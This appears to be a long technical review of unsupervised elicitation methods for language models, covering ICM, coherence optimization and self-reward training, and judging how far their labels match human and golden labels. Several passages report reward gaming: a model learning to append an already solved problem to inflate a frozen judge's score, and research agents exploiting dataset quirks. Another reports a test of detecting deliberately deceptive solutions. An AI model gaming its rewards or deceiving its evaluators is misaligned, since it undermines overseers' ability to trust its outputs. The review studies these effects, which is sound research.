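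GPT-4o was a much more capable model than Llama, and OpenAI had trained it heavily on human feedback. Llama still learned less from GPT-4o's labels than from its own on all four tasks. The gap was 1.9 points on GSM8K, 2.7 on author's gender, 2.8 on Alpaca and 9.0 on TruthfulQA, where only ICM benefited from the leaked answer key.

On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels and single human labels led to almost the same accuracy (65.2% and 65.5%). The team suggests that human feedback may limit how well commercial models can judge helpfulness, but two similar scores are weak evidence for that. GPT-4o judged each claim separately, while ICM chose labels that fit together, so comparing their results doesn't separate the effect of the labeler from the effect of the labeling method. Running a coherence search on GPT-4o's judgments would separate the two.

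Wen and colleagues also report that ICM beat Llama's official chat models, which answered without any examples. This comparison is lopsided because the ICM models had just been fine-tuned on thousands of claims in exactly the test format. Wen and colleagues acknowledge in their shorter post that, to their knowledge, the chat models had not been trained directly on these tasks. The result shows that general assistant training doesn't prepare a model for a specific judging task, but it is little evidence about whose labels are better.

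### Where people do worse than the model

Predicting an author's gender is the only one of the four tasks that the team chose because models are far better at it than people. The posts come from an academic collection in which bloggers reported their own gender, so the right answers are available. The team hired five native speakers with long experience of reading and writing to label 48 training pairs and 100 test pairs. They were right on 53.8% of the training pairs and 60% of the test pairs. ICM's accuracy was 79.7%.

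These human figures are probably averages over individual annotators, since 53.8% matches 129 correct verdicts out of 240 (five people judging 48 pairs) but no whole number of correct answers out of 48. A majority vote would do better. If five people are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 68% of the time, still about 12 points below ICM.

The evidence that the annotators were weak is clearer than the evidence that ICM helped. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the base model without any labels, compared with 65% in the original paper, and about 78% with golden examples. They aren't sure why their figures differ, though the prompt format may be part of the reason. If their figures are right, the model already did much better than the annotators before it had any labels, and even perfect labels could add only about three points.

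### Reward models for Claude

Production labels are a harder test. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on Anthropic's production data and another on Alpaca. The first did much better, which they attributed to better human labels and more complex examples. They scored reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark that pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt. The score is the share of pairs in which the reward model rates the better answer higher, so guessing gets 0.5.

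For the January 2026 revision, the team built reward models from two base models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained each on 512 and on 5,000 preference pairs, once with ICM's labels and once with production human labels.

With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, ICM beat 512 human labels by 15.2% on Haiku and 6% on Sonnet. The team doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but the human-label scores can be roughly estimated from either reading, as shown in the third row.

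| Training data | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ICM, 512 pairs | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| ICM, 5,000 pairs | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Human labels, 512 pairs (reconstructed) | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Human labels, 5,000 pairs | slightly below 0.69 | above 0.79 |

The headline comparison gives ICM about ten times as much data, which is reasonable in practice because unlabelled pairs cost much less than expert labels. With equal amounts of data, the reconstructed scores suggest that ICM was ahead on Haiku and about level on Sonnet. ICM's 6% advantage on Sonnet would then come almost entirely from the extra pairs rather than better labels.

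Compared with 5,000 human labels, ICM still did slightly better on Haiku but worse on Sonnet. Part of the difference comes from two difficult portions of RewardBench, hard chat questions and maths. Most of the reward models were close to guessing on these, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. Training on those labels evidently taught Sonnet something, or drew out something, that the coherence search had missed.

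The team considers this unsurprising, since an unsupervised method can't go beyond what the model already has in it, while high-quality human labels can. They still expect ICM to do better than human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks being labeled. The comparison between Haiku and Sonnet doesn't support that forecast, because human labels did better on the more capable of the two. It doesn't refute the forecast either, because the forecast concerns tasks where human labels are poor, and Anthropic's production labels are good.

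### Assistants trained on the two reward models

The team tested whether the two Sonnet reward models, one trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs and one on human labels, could train a good assistant. They used each to train a Claude 4 Sonnet base model by reinforcement learning. Each run lasted 250,000 episodes (an episode is one scored attempt at a task) on a mixture of maths, coding and instruction-following. ICM had labelled the pairs using a one-sentence description, that one output is more helpful, harmless and honest than the other.

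The team then gave both assistants the prompts from RewardBench and had a production reward model built on Claude 4 Opus score the answers. The assistants scored equally well on average, but the one trained on ICM's labels did better on chat and safety, while the one trained on human labels did better on maths and code. The team suspects that Anthropic's human labels are especially good where answers are clearly right or wrong.

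The assistant trained on ICM's labels also improved faster, at 2.5 times the speed on chat questions. This could be because the ICM reward model gave a clearer signal, or because it rewarded something easy to learn that the judge also happened to rate highly, such as a certain style, which would matter most in chat.

The judge was one of Anthropic's own reward models. It was probably trained on human labels similar to those behind the human-supervised assistant, which should favour that assistant and makes the tie more impressive. But one reward model can easily miss the same faults as another, and Wen's earlier study of misled evaluators showed that training can raise approval while barely changing correctness. Human judgments would be better evidence for chat, as would checked answers for maths and code.

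### From June 2025 to January 2026

The first version of the paper had a stronger result on older models. Wen and colleagues started with nearly 400,000 examples from the data used to train the public Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used ICM to label 6,000 of them, trained a first reward model on those, and used it to label the rest. They then trained the final reward model on the full set, so only about 1.5% of the labels came directly from the coherence search.

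| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built from | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Preference data | nearly 400,000 examples, 6,000 labelled by ICM | 5,000 pairs, all labelled by ICM |
| Assistant built from | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Reinforcement learning | 20,000 episodes | 250,000 episodes |
| Judge | Reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reward model based on Claude 4 Opus |
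| ICM's reward model against the human-supervised one | 75.0% to 72.2% | behind on average |
| ICM's assistant against the human-supervised one | won 60% of comparisons | level on average |

In the June abstract, Wen and colleagues claimed that "both the reward model and the assistant outperform their human-supervised counterparts". In the revised abstract, the assistant matches its counterpart on average but does worse on maths and coding. The revision kept the benchmark claims and the claim that unsupervised elicitation can match or exceed human supervision even when training a general assistant. Their forum post still has the June abstract.

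The June result was already modest in one respect, because the assistant trained on ICM's labels was compared with a small-scale human-supervised model made for the experiment, not with the released product. It won 60% of its comparisons against that baseline, while the public Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92%. Wen and colleagues had expected this gap, because Anthropic had trained the public model for much longer, on more data and with a better-matched reward model.

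Wen and colleagues also admitted in a footnote that building the reward model from Claude 3 Haiku was an oversight, since the assistant came from the newer Claude 3.5 Haiku. The revision uses Claude 4 Sonnet for both. Too much else changed at the same time to tell which change removed ICM's advantage, but the reward-model results offer a likely explanation. If weaker models gain less from good human labels than stronger ones do, then the June experiment favoured ICM most because it used the weakest reward model.

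### Whether the models had seen the answers

GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca are public, so Llama's pretraining data may include them. If it does, some of what looks like elicited understanding could be remembered answers. The team can't check because Meta hasn't released that data, but the January revision gives four reasons to worry less.

The first piece of evidence against memorisation is that the base models scored close to chance when asked without examples. This evidence is weak, because the same models reached 77% and 91% after training on their own labels. A low score without examples therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information, and the models could still have memorised the answers.

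The team also points out that it changed the format of GSM8K and TruthfulQA to true-or-false questions. That would stop a model from reciting a memorised passage, but the model could still remember that the answer to the question about Arnel's pencils is 5 and reject every solution that ends in another number.

A better argument against contamination is that most of the ICM experiments use Llama models. Earlier research found that Alibaba's Qwen models improve on benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, a sign that the answers were already in their training data. Llama models don't improve this way. This finding doesn't address contamination in the author's gender task, where the blog posts have been public for many years and the base model did well without any labels.

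The last argument is the strongest, because Anthropic's production data was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text, so ICM's labels there can't have come from memory. But in that experiment ICM did worse than human labels on the reward model and only matched them on the assistant. So the comparison least open to contamination has the most modest result, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it because the data and the base model are private.

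Contamination would affect the comparison with golden labels less than the scores themselves, because fine-tuning on golden labels would also bring out memorised answers and both scores would rise. Those scores would then overstate the accuracy to expect on a new task whose answers nobody has published.

### What people still do

Only the labeling is unsupervised, since people still describe the task and set the consistency rules. For practical use, the team proposes combining ICM with constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. People would write the principles, ICM would label which of two answers follows each principle more closely, and a reward model trained on those labels would guide the assistant's training.

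People would also have to check that the model understands each principle as they meant it. The team suggests doing this with scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone, such as having a model write critiques of an answer. This step deserves more attention than the paper gives it. A coherence search tends to select labels that follow a single idea, so a model that misreads a principle will tend to misread it the same way across the whole dataset. Unlike random noise, this error won't average out, but it may be easier to catch because it should appear in simple cases that people can judge.

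### Newer models

Claude 4 Sonnet is the most capable model for which the team compared ICM with human labels. Follow-up work has mostly used smaller or older models. Canavan and colleagues, who warn that earlier evaluations may be overoptimistic, used Llama 3.1 in a paper published in February 2026. They tested bootstrapping, in which a model's predictions become the examples for its next round, instead of ICM's slower search, because bootstrapping had produced labels of similar accuracy. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters or fewer and did not include a comparison with golden labels.

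A related project gives some indirect evidence about whether such methods also work on production models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

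People gave each agent a short, vague research direction, such as combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training. The researchers attributed this to the agents' tendency to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they are given. This was not a test of ICM, but it is a reason not to assume that a match with golden labels on Llama will carry over to a larger model and a company's own data.

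## Which parts of the method produce the gains

ICM starts from random labels, bases new predictions on earlier ones, enforces logical rules and scores how well the labels predict one another. The benchmark results don't show which of these steps matters, or even whether the labels have to be good. A model that only needs to find out what the task is might learn that from fairly bad labels.

### Scrambled labels of equal accuracy

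Wen and colleagues checked whether Llama just tolerates bad labels. They made a second set of labels as accurate as ICM's but with randomly placed mistakes, and put each set into many-shot prompts for the base models. ICM's labels always led to substantially higher test accuracy. The team suspects that ICM's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task.

That is plausible because ICM probably mislabels mostly claims that the model itself misjudges, so the wrong labels seem consistent with the others. Random mistakes also fall on easy claims, and a prompt that labels an obviously wrong sum "True" gives the model evidence that "True" means something other than "correct".

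The test compares ICM's labels with scrambled labels, not with other labels from the same model. Any labels the model produces will tend to contain mistakes that fit its own biases, so the result can't show that ICM's search or its mutual-predictability score is necessary. If the team scrambled the labels one at a time, the scrambled Alpaca set also contained contradictory pairs, which ICM repairs.

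The test also covers only prompting, while most of the main results come from fine-tuning, where random mistakes may do less harm. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied this in reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model samples several answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected reward becomes

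$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r.$$

Training uses only the difference between each answer's reward and the average reward for its problem, so the constant $\varepsilon$ drops out. The expected update then has the same direction as the correct one and $1-2\varepsilon$ times its length, or 0.4 times when 30% of the rewards are wrong. In measurements on a Qwen model, randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards also left the direction intact. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same fraction by choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the direction changed.

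A coherence search favours labels that follow one pattern, so its mistakes may well be systematic. If they are, scrambled labels might work as well as ICM's, or better, for fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Wen and colleagues did not run that comparison.

### Rebuilding the method from cheaper steps

Shrivastava and colleagues built simple methods from four of ICM's ingredients (random labels in the prompt, logical consistency, bootstrapping, and bootstrapping on confident predictions only), leaving out the explicit mutual-predictability score. They used the same datasets as Wen and colleagues and tested the resulting labels both in prompts and in fine-tuning.

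The team tested random labels by drawing a few examples, marking half of them "True" and half "False" at random, and putting them in the prompt. The labels contain no information about which claims are correct, but the examples show the model the format, a claim followed by a verdict. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labelled example came within one point of prompts with golden labels. Four randomly labelled examples beat zero-shot prompting by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on GSM8K then levelled off at about 61% with random labels, while adding golden examples kept raising it, to about 68% with sixteen. On the task of judging which blog post a man wrote, random labels made the model significantly worse than no examples, perhaps because the labels conflicted with what it had already learned about the task.

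Across the three main benchmarks, random labels recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with golden labels. So on Alpaca, at least, almost all of the benefit of golden examples comes from something other than their labels.

On Alpaca, enforcing consistency can recover knowledge that a zero-shot accuracy near 50% doesn't reveal. Suppose the model's truth score (the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False") is +1.2 for "A is better than B" and +0.9 for "B is better than A" (invented numbers). If the claims are judged separately, both are labeled "True" and exactly one label is correct, so a model that always does this scores 50% however well it compares replies. The Alpaca consistency rule labels the claim with the higher score "True" and the other "False", which cancels any general lean towards "True".

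Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected in this way almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. Training between batches also contributed to these results. The model labelled 512 claims, trained on them, and then labelled the next 512 with its updated weights, for three passes through the data. When the team instead fixed all the labels at the start, the method did significantly worse on the small training sets.

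Bootstrapping started from zero-shot predictions on a random subset and ran for two rounds, with eight examples in the first and 128 in the second (32 when the labels were for fine-tuning). Performance on TruthfulQA moved closer to that of golden examples with each round. GSM8K needed at least two rounds to improve much, and Alpaca hardly improved because random labels had already brought it to the ceiling. On the blog posts, one round was enough to match golden examples. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most a point or two.

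**Confident predictions only.** ICM's rejection step might make the model label easy claims before hard ones. To imitate this, the team kept only the 64 most confident "True" and 64 most confident "False" predictions from each subset of 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, because the model's most confident answers there were much more accurate than the rest. The advantage mostly disappeared with more rounds, and on the other two benchmarks it was small even after one round.

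| Ingredient | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | +10 points, then stuck near 61% | +13 points | within a point of golden labels |
| Consistency, with fine-tuning | nearly golden | falls short | nearly golden |
| Bootstrapping | helps from the second round | helps every round | adds little |
| Confident predictions only | adds little | helps in the first round | adds little |

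Bootstrapping with consistency enforced between rounds did best. It recovered 83 to 100% of the gap to golden labels when its labels were used in prompts and 91 to 99% when they were used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on labels from random few-shot prompts recovered 62 to 96%. Wen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on golden labels raised accuracy on GSM8K by 30 points. With a gain of that size, recovering 91% leaves the model less than three points below one fine-tuned on golden labels.

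Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and consistency are the most useful parts of ICM, whereas Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important term. These views are closer than they sound, because in bootstrapping the model picks each new label in light of the existing ones, which tends to make the set mutually predictable without anyone computing the score. The evidence is mainly against the compute-heavy part of ICM, which rescores the whole set for every proposed label. The comparison with ICM itself is less direct, because the original code failed on a rerun and Shrivastava and colleagues had only the published figures, which came from prompts with the stray final space.

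### Ten times as much data

The near-match with golden labels holds for about 2,000 training examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, training on golden labels gained about 10 points, while most of the simple methods they tested gained nothing. Some fell to 50 to 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

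The collapse probably comes from the feedback loop, since a model that trains on its own mistakes repeats them when it labels the next batch. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse. But when the labels were generated this way by bootstrapping or random few-shot prompting, with consistency enforced, the large set was no more useful than the small one.

The team argues that a large training run teaches the model something new as well as eliciting what it already knows. If so, the two kinds of label match at 2,000 examples because both make the task clear, but only correct labels can improve the model further. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, argued that ICM's advantage over a small set of human labels would probably grow for their Claude reward models, because unlabelled data is practically unlimited. Nobody has published a test of ICM at the training-set sizes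 where the simple methods stopped improving.

### How the answer key helps and hurts on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is the hardest of the three benchmarks to interpret because its consistency rule leaks information about the correct labels. In the question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the rule gives the four wrong answers the same label. Three of them are easy to reject, and rejecting them also rejects Saint Petersburg, which is tempting because it isn't a capital.

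The simple methods apply the rule by finding the answer with the highest truth score and marking its whole group "True". This makes every label for the question right if the model is most confident in a correct answer, including labels it would otherwise have got wrong, but every label wrong if it is most confident in an incorrect answer such as Saint Petersburg. Popular opinion is often false on the questions in TruthfulQA, and the model's most confident answer may reflect that opinion. This may explain why zero-shot predictions with enforced consistency fell short here despite the leak.

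ICM is less prone to that failure, because marking four contradictory answers "True" lowers the mutual predictability of its labels. The leak therefore probably helps ICM more reliably than it helps the simple methods, which makes TruthfulQA a poor benchmark for deciding whether the full search is worth the extra computation.

### A probe built on the same idea

Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe modelled on mutual predictability, but it only matched CCS. Their explanation is that both maximise a margin, the width of the gap between two groups of activations.

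Mutual predictability becomes a margin when a linear probe makes the predictions. For each candidate labelling, the probe is trained on all the examples but one and scored on how confidently it predicts the label of the one left out. If the labels split the activations into two clumps with a wide gap, the left-out example lands far from the boundary, on the side that matches its label. At a distance of 3 on the probe's scale, the probability of its label is $\sigma(3)$, or 0.95. If the gap is narrow, the example may land near the boundary, where the probability is close to 0.5. The labelling with the best score is therefore the one with the widest gap.

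Either objective would select a feature that splits the activations more widely than truth does. Shrivastava and colleagues were surprised mainly by how well such methods work on datasets that contain no other prominent feature.

### Majority votes and low entropy

Other researchers have trained models on their own judgments without searching for labels. These methods handle each question separately and reward answers for self-consistency or for confidence, meaning that the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens.

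*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes majority-vote training, which samples several answers to a problem, treats the most frequent one as correct and rewards the answers that match it. The method depends on the vote being more accurate than a typical single answer. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and compared majority voting with rewards based on correct answers and with their own reward, self-certainty. Self-certainty is the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution.

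| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most frequent answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

On maths, the most frequent answer worked about as well as the correct one. Some of these gains resemble the effect of random labels in a prompt. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training because it produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format, and training on self-certainty raised its score to 71.1%. The model is very unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) likewise attributes its largest gains to maths models that started near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, but it also found strong improvements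 in models that already followed them.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with low entropy as its only reward did as well as or better than models trained by reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. One of the paper's methods lowers the entropy of each prediction while the model is answering, without changing the weights. An improvement without any training is strong evidence that the model already had the ability.

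Later experiments showed that these rewards break down easily. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up printing the same character whatever the prompt, and the 3-billion-parameter model improved at first, then steadily declined. Self-certainty was more stable, but only while the confidence estimates came from the model in training. When a frozen copy of the original model was the judge, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score but ruined its accuracy.

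Majority voting also allows a shortcut, since a model that answers "0" to every problem always agrees with itself. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a given problem, the reward pushes the model towards whichever answer it already considers most likely, right or wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

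*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces success to pretraining. Qwen models, which have seen a great deal of mathematics, improved with self-made rewards on maths and science, while Llama models did not. Both families failed on graph puzzles. A small Llama base model succeeded only after the team fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, and extra pretraining in the subject strengthened the effect. The results of Zhao and colleagues fit this pattern. Self-certainty added about 12 points on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-3B but fewer than four for an instruction-tuned Llama of the same size, and the Llama base model stayed near zero.

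Wilson and colleagues offer the best explanation of why majority voting works when it does. The proof considers a single problem and ignores that all problems share the same weights. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution to the update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so the rest of the batch can outweigh a wrong label. In the first batch for one Qwen model, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and by a first-order estimate the update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them. This happens only if the mistakes are unrelated. A widely held misconception would push the model in the same direction on many problems, and a larger batch would not average it out. Even on maths, where the mistakes were unrelated, training on correct answers gave better results on held-out problems than training on majority answers.

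## Why coherent labels might be accurate ones

Unrelated mistakes largely cancel out in majority voting, but a coherence search may make systematic errors, so it needs a different justification. The main attempt to provide one is *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), in which Tianyi Qiu, Ahmed Hani Ismail, Zhonghao He and Shi Feng argue that coherent answers are easy to compress, and that an easily compressed set of answers is more likely to be right on questions nobody has checked.

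### The probability of a whole set of answers

Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of them together. The model takes the questions in some order and conditions each answer on the earlier ones:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid q_n,\; a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}),$$

where $a_n$ is the answer to question $q_n$. Coherence is never above zero, and higher is better.

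Their example has two questions, which sauce someone puts on burgers and which they dip fries in. Leaving out some tiny probabilities, the model expects these combinations:

| | Mayo on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo on fries | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

On burgers, mustard has the highest total probability, at 0.35, and mayo has 0.30. On fries, ketchup has the highest, at 0.35, and mayo again has 0.30. A model that answers each question separately could therefore pick mustard and ketchup, a pair with a probability of 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51. The most coherent pair is mayo on both, with a probability of 0.3 and a coherence of −1.74.

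The example also shows how coherence can differ from accuracy. If the table describes real people, answering "mayo" twice gives the best chance of getting both questions right. But Qiu and colleagues, like the benchmarks, score accuracy as the share of correct answers, and by that standard answering "mustard" and "ketchup" scores 35%, while answering "mayo" twice scores 30%.

### Counting answers in bits

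An ideal compression scheme uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a message with probability $p$, so $-\chi$ is the number of bits it takes to write down a set of answers for someone who has the model. A set of 256 true-or-false labels takes 256 bits if the model gives each one a probability of 0.5, and about 39 bits if it gives each one 0.9.

Few answer sets have short descriptions. At most $2^{50}$ sets can have a probability of $2^{-50}$ or more, so if one of them matches a large number of trusted labels, luck is an unlikely explanation. Among $2^{400}$ sets, it is much easier to find one that matches the trusted labels well and does badly elsewhere. To make this precise, suppose that $N$ randomly chosen questions have trusted labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the accuracy of every answer set on those questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

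$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 trusted labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the last two terms in the numerator add up to 5.8. The gap is then at most $\sqrt{105.8/2000}$, or 0.23, for a 50-bit answer set and 0.63 for a 400-bit set. A 50-bit set that matches 90% of the trusted labels is therefore at least 67% accurate overall.

The guarantee weakens quickly because the answers to the unlabelled questions also add to the bit count. Two thousand labels with a probability of 0.9 each take about 304 bits, which allows a gap of 0.55. Even if such a set matched all 1,000 trusted labels, the bound would guarantee only 45% accuracy, less than the 50% expected from random guessing on true-or-false questions.

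The bound is also useful only with trusted labels, because it limits the difference between two accuracies without ensuring that either is high. A short, coherent set of falsehoods easily satisfies it, and only the trusted labels would show that they are false.

### What the paper proves and what it conjectures

Any model can supply the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues call this model the prior, and show that the guaranteed accuracy depends on how many bits it takes to encode the true answers under it. If the true answers take 50 bits to encode, choosing the answer set that best balances a short encoding with fit to 1,000 trusted labels guarantees an accuracy of at least 54%. In their optimality theorem, the guarantee is highest for the prior whose probabilities are closest to the distribution of true answers. They take this as an argument for using pretrained models, which have learned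 from the largest available sample of text.

The theorem covers only worst cases. It requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than the description length, so for a set with a 50-bit description it might be 500, which means a one in $2^{500}$ chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 trusted labels, the theorem then subtracts $\sqrt{2 \times 500/1000} = 1$ from the accuracy, which leaves no guarantee. Reducing this to 0.14 would take 50,000 labels. Qiu and colleagues warn that a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others on typical problems, and they did not compare theirs with other ways of penalising complicated answers.

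ICM has no trusted labels at all. For this case they offer a conjecture, based on the idea that pretraining already counts as supervision. Let $B$ be the examples the model has trained on and $A$ a set of new answers. Then

$$\log P(A \mid B) + \log P(B) = \log P(A) + \log P(B \mid A).$$

Since $B$ is fixed, the answers that are most coherent for the trained model also have the best total on the right-hand side. They have to be simple in themselves and make the training examples easy to predict. This identity is exact if the model's probabilities obey the ordinary rules of probability, but it concerns predictability, not accuracy. To connect the two, Qiu and colleagues assume that a model's loss is roughly proportional to its error rate and that averages converge as the number of questions grows. They state that they haven't proved either assumption in general. The conjecture also requires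 the number of unlabelled questions to be comparable to the number of relevant supervised examples.

The theory also assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter. In the sauce table, starting with mustard gives $0.35 \times 0.5 = 0.175$, and starting with ketchup gives the same product. A perfect Bayesian reasoner always satisfies this chain rule. A language model reads the examples in its prompt in sequence, and fine-tuning processes them in batches, so changing their order can change the probability. Qiu and colleagues call the rule a first-order approximation, citing research that likens both in-context learning and fine-tuning to Bayesian inference. They expect order to matter less when the examples are well mixed, but they don't measure how far real models depart from the rule.

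### Sampling, debate and bootstrapping

The algorithm, Gibbs sampling, redraws one answer at a time and eventually produces each set of answers with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta\chi}$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. In the sauce example, it would produce the mayo pair 30% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 68% at $\beta = 4$ and 98% at $\beta = 10$.

The same example shows how a low temperature can trap the sampler. Suppose we change the four zeros in the table to 0.01 and the cells of 0.175 to 0.165. Starting from mustard and ketchup, the sampler must pass through a mismatched pair to reach the mayo pair. When it redraws the burger sauce, it picks mayo about once in 34 tries at $\beta = 1$ but only once in 148,000 at $\beta = 4$.

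Exact sampling by fine-tuning would need a new training run for every answer. A version that needs fewer runs trains on a random subset of the current answers and resamples all the others at once. It starts each round from the original model, because repeatedly training a model on its own output usually degrades it. The pseudocode for ICM's fold-based version does not restart this way.

In AI safety, debate usually means that two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Qiu and colleagues describe a version without a judge, in which the model answers two questions, "Why is P correct?" and "Why is P incorrect?" The model resamples each answer given the other, so this form of debate is Gibbs sampling with two answers. It produces two arguments that anticipate each other, but it doesn't determine whether P is correct.

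The printed pseudocode updates both sides at the same time, which breaks the equivalence. If the sauce example starts with mayo on burgers and ketchup on fries, the burger answer adapts to ketchup and becomes mustard or "other", while the fries answer adapts to mayo and becomes mayo. The new pair doesn't match either, and no later pair will, as long as the zeros in the table are exact. Updating the two sides in turn avoids the problem.

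Even when models stop changing their answers during a discussion, those answers may be wrong. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small language models discussed factual claims, and some models confidently agreed on false ones.

In the simplest form of bootstrapping, the model answers each question given its earlier answers and never revises them. If it samples each answer from its own probabilities, it produces each set of answers with exactly its joint probability, which matches Gibbs sampling at $\beta = 1$. In practice, bootstrapping usually keeps the most likely answer to each question. This can miss the most coherent set, as in the sauce example, where it would rule out mayo at the first question.

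ICM's mutual predictability score conditions each label on all the others, whereas coherence conditions it only on the earlier ones. Mutual predictability can therefore favour answers that predict each other well but are implausible together. Suppose mayo on both foods has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.3, and the four other pairs share the rest equally. Each mayo answer still predicts the other with certainty, so the pair has a mutual predictability of 0, the maximum, while mustard and ketchup score −2. Coherence ranks mustard and ketchup higher, at −2.0 against −6.6 for the mayo pair, because it includes the first answer's probability.

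According to the paper's abstract, debate, bootstrapping and ICM are all special cases of coherence optimization. In the conclusion of the revised version, only debate is described as an exact instance, and the other two as close relatives.

### Small experiments

Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. In one, GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied maths, sometimes honestly and sometimes when told to make them "incorrect but convincing". A much weaker model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored them directly. The honest solutions scored higher when the team subtracted the log-probabilities of the individual solutions from that of the whole group. This difference measures only how much the solutions help to predict one another.

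The proposed explanation is that a false argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits poorly with solutions to related problems. The result is promising because the weak model could not have checked the maths. However, the theory's definition of coherence includes the individual probabilities, which favoured the deceptive solutions here, so the experiment supports a modified version of the measure. Wrong solutions that all followed from one false premise would also be a harder test than solutions from a model prompted to deceive.

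Another experiment used Gibbs sampling to improve the answers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model to 100 GSM8K questions. Conditioning only on the current answers was unstable, so half of the sampling weight went to the starting prompt. Each round used a quarter of the answers as examples, and accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. In an appendix run described as using the same setup, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 44.9%, and from 30.5% to 38.1% on 200 held-out questions. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two runs. Meta reports 44.4% for this model with a different prompt, so the sampler may have recovered ability that the starting prompt didn't bring out.

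The team also compared different kinds of prior. They measured the coherence of eight chatbots' answers to open research questions and compared it with the chatbots' rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two replies. As the prior grew larger, the match between coherence and ranking improved most when the prior was a base model and least when it was a model trained as a chat assistant. This agrees with the theorem, but eight chatbots are a small sample, and users' votes are an imperfect measure of truth.

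### Too much coherence

Maximising coherence can change answers in ways unrelated to truth. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, which did not change. One answer about photosynthesis came to include the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Only a quarter of the questions were emotional, so the sampler was not simply following the majority. The team describes this setup as lightly cherry-picked and says that two others gave similar but less consistent results.

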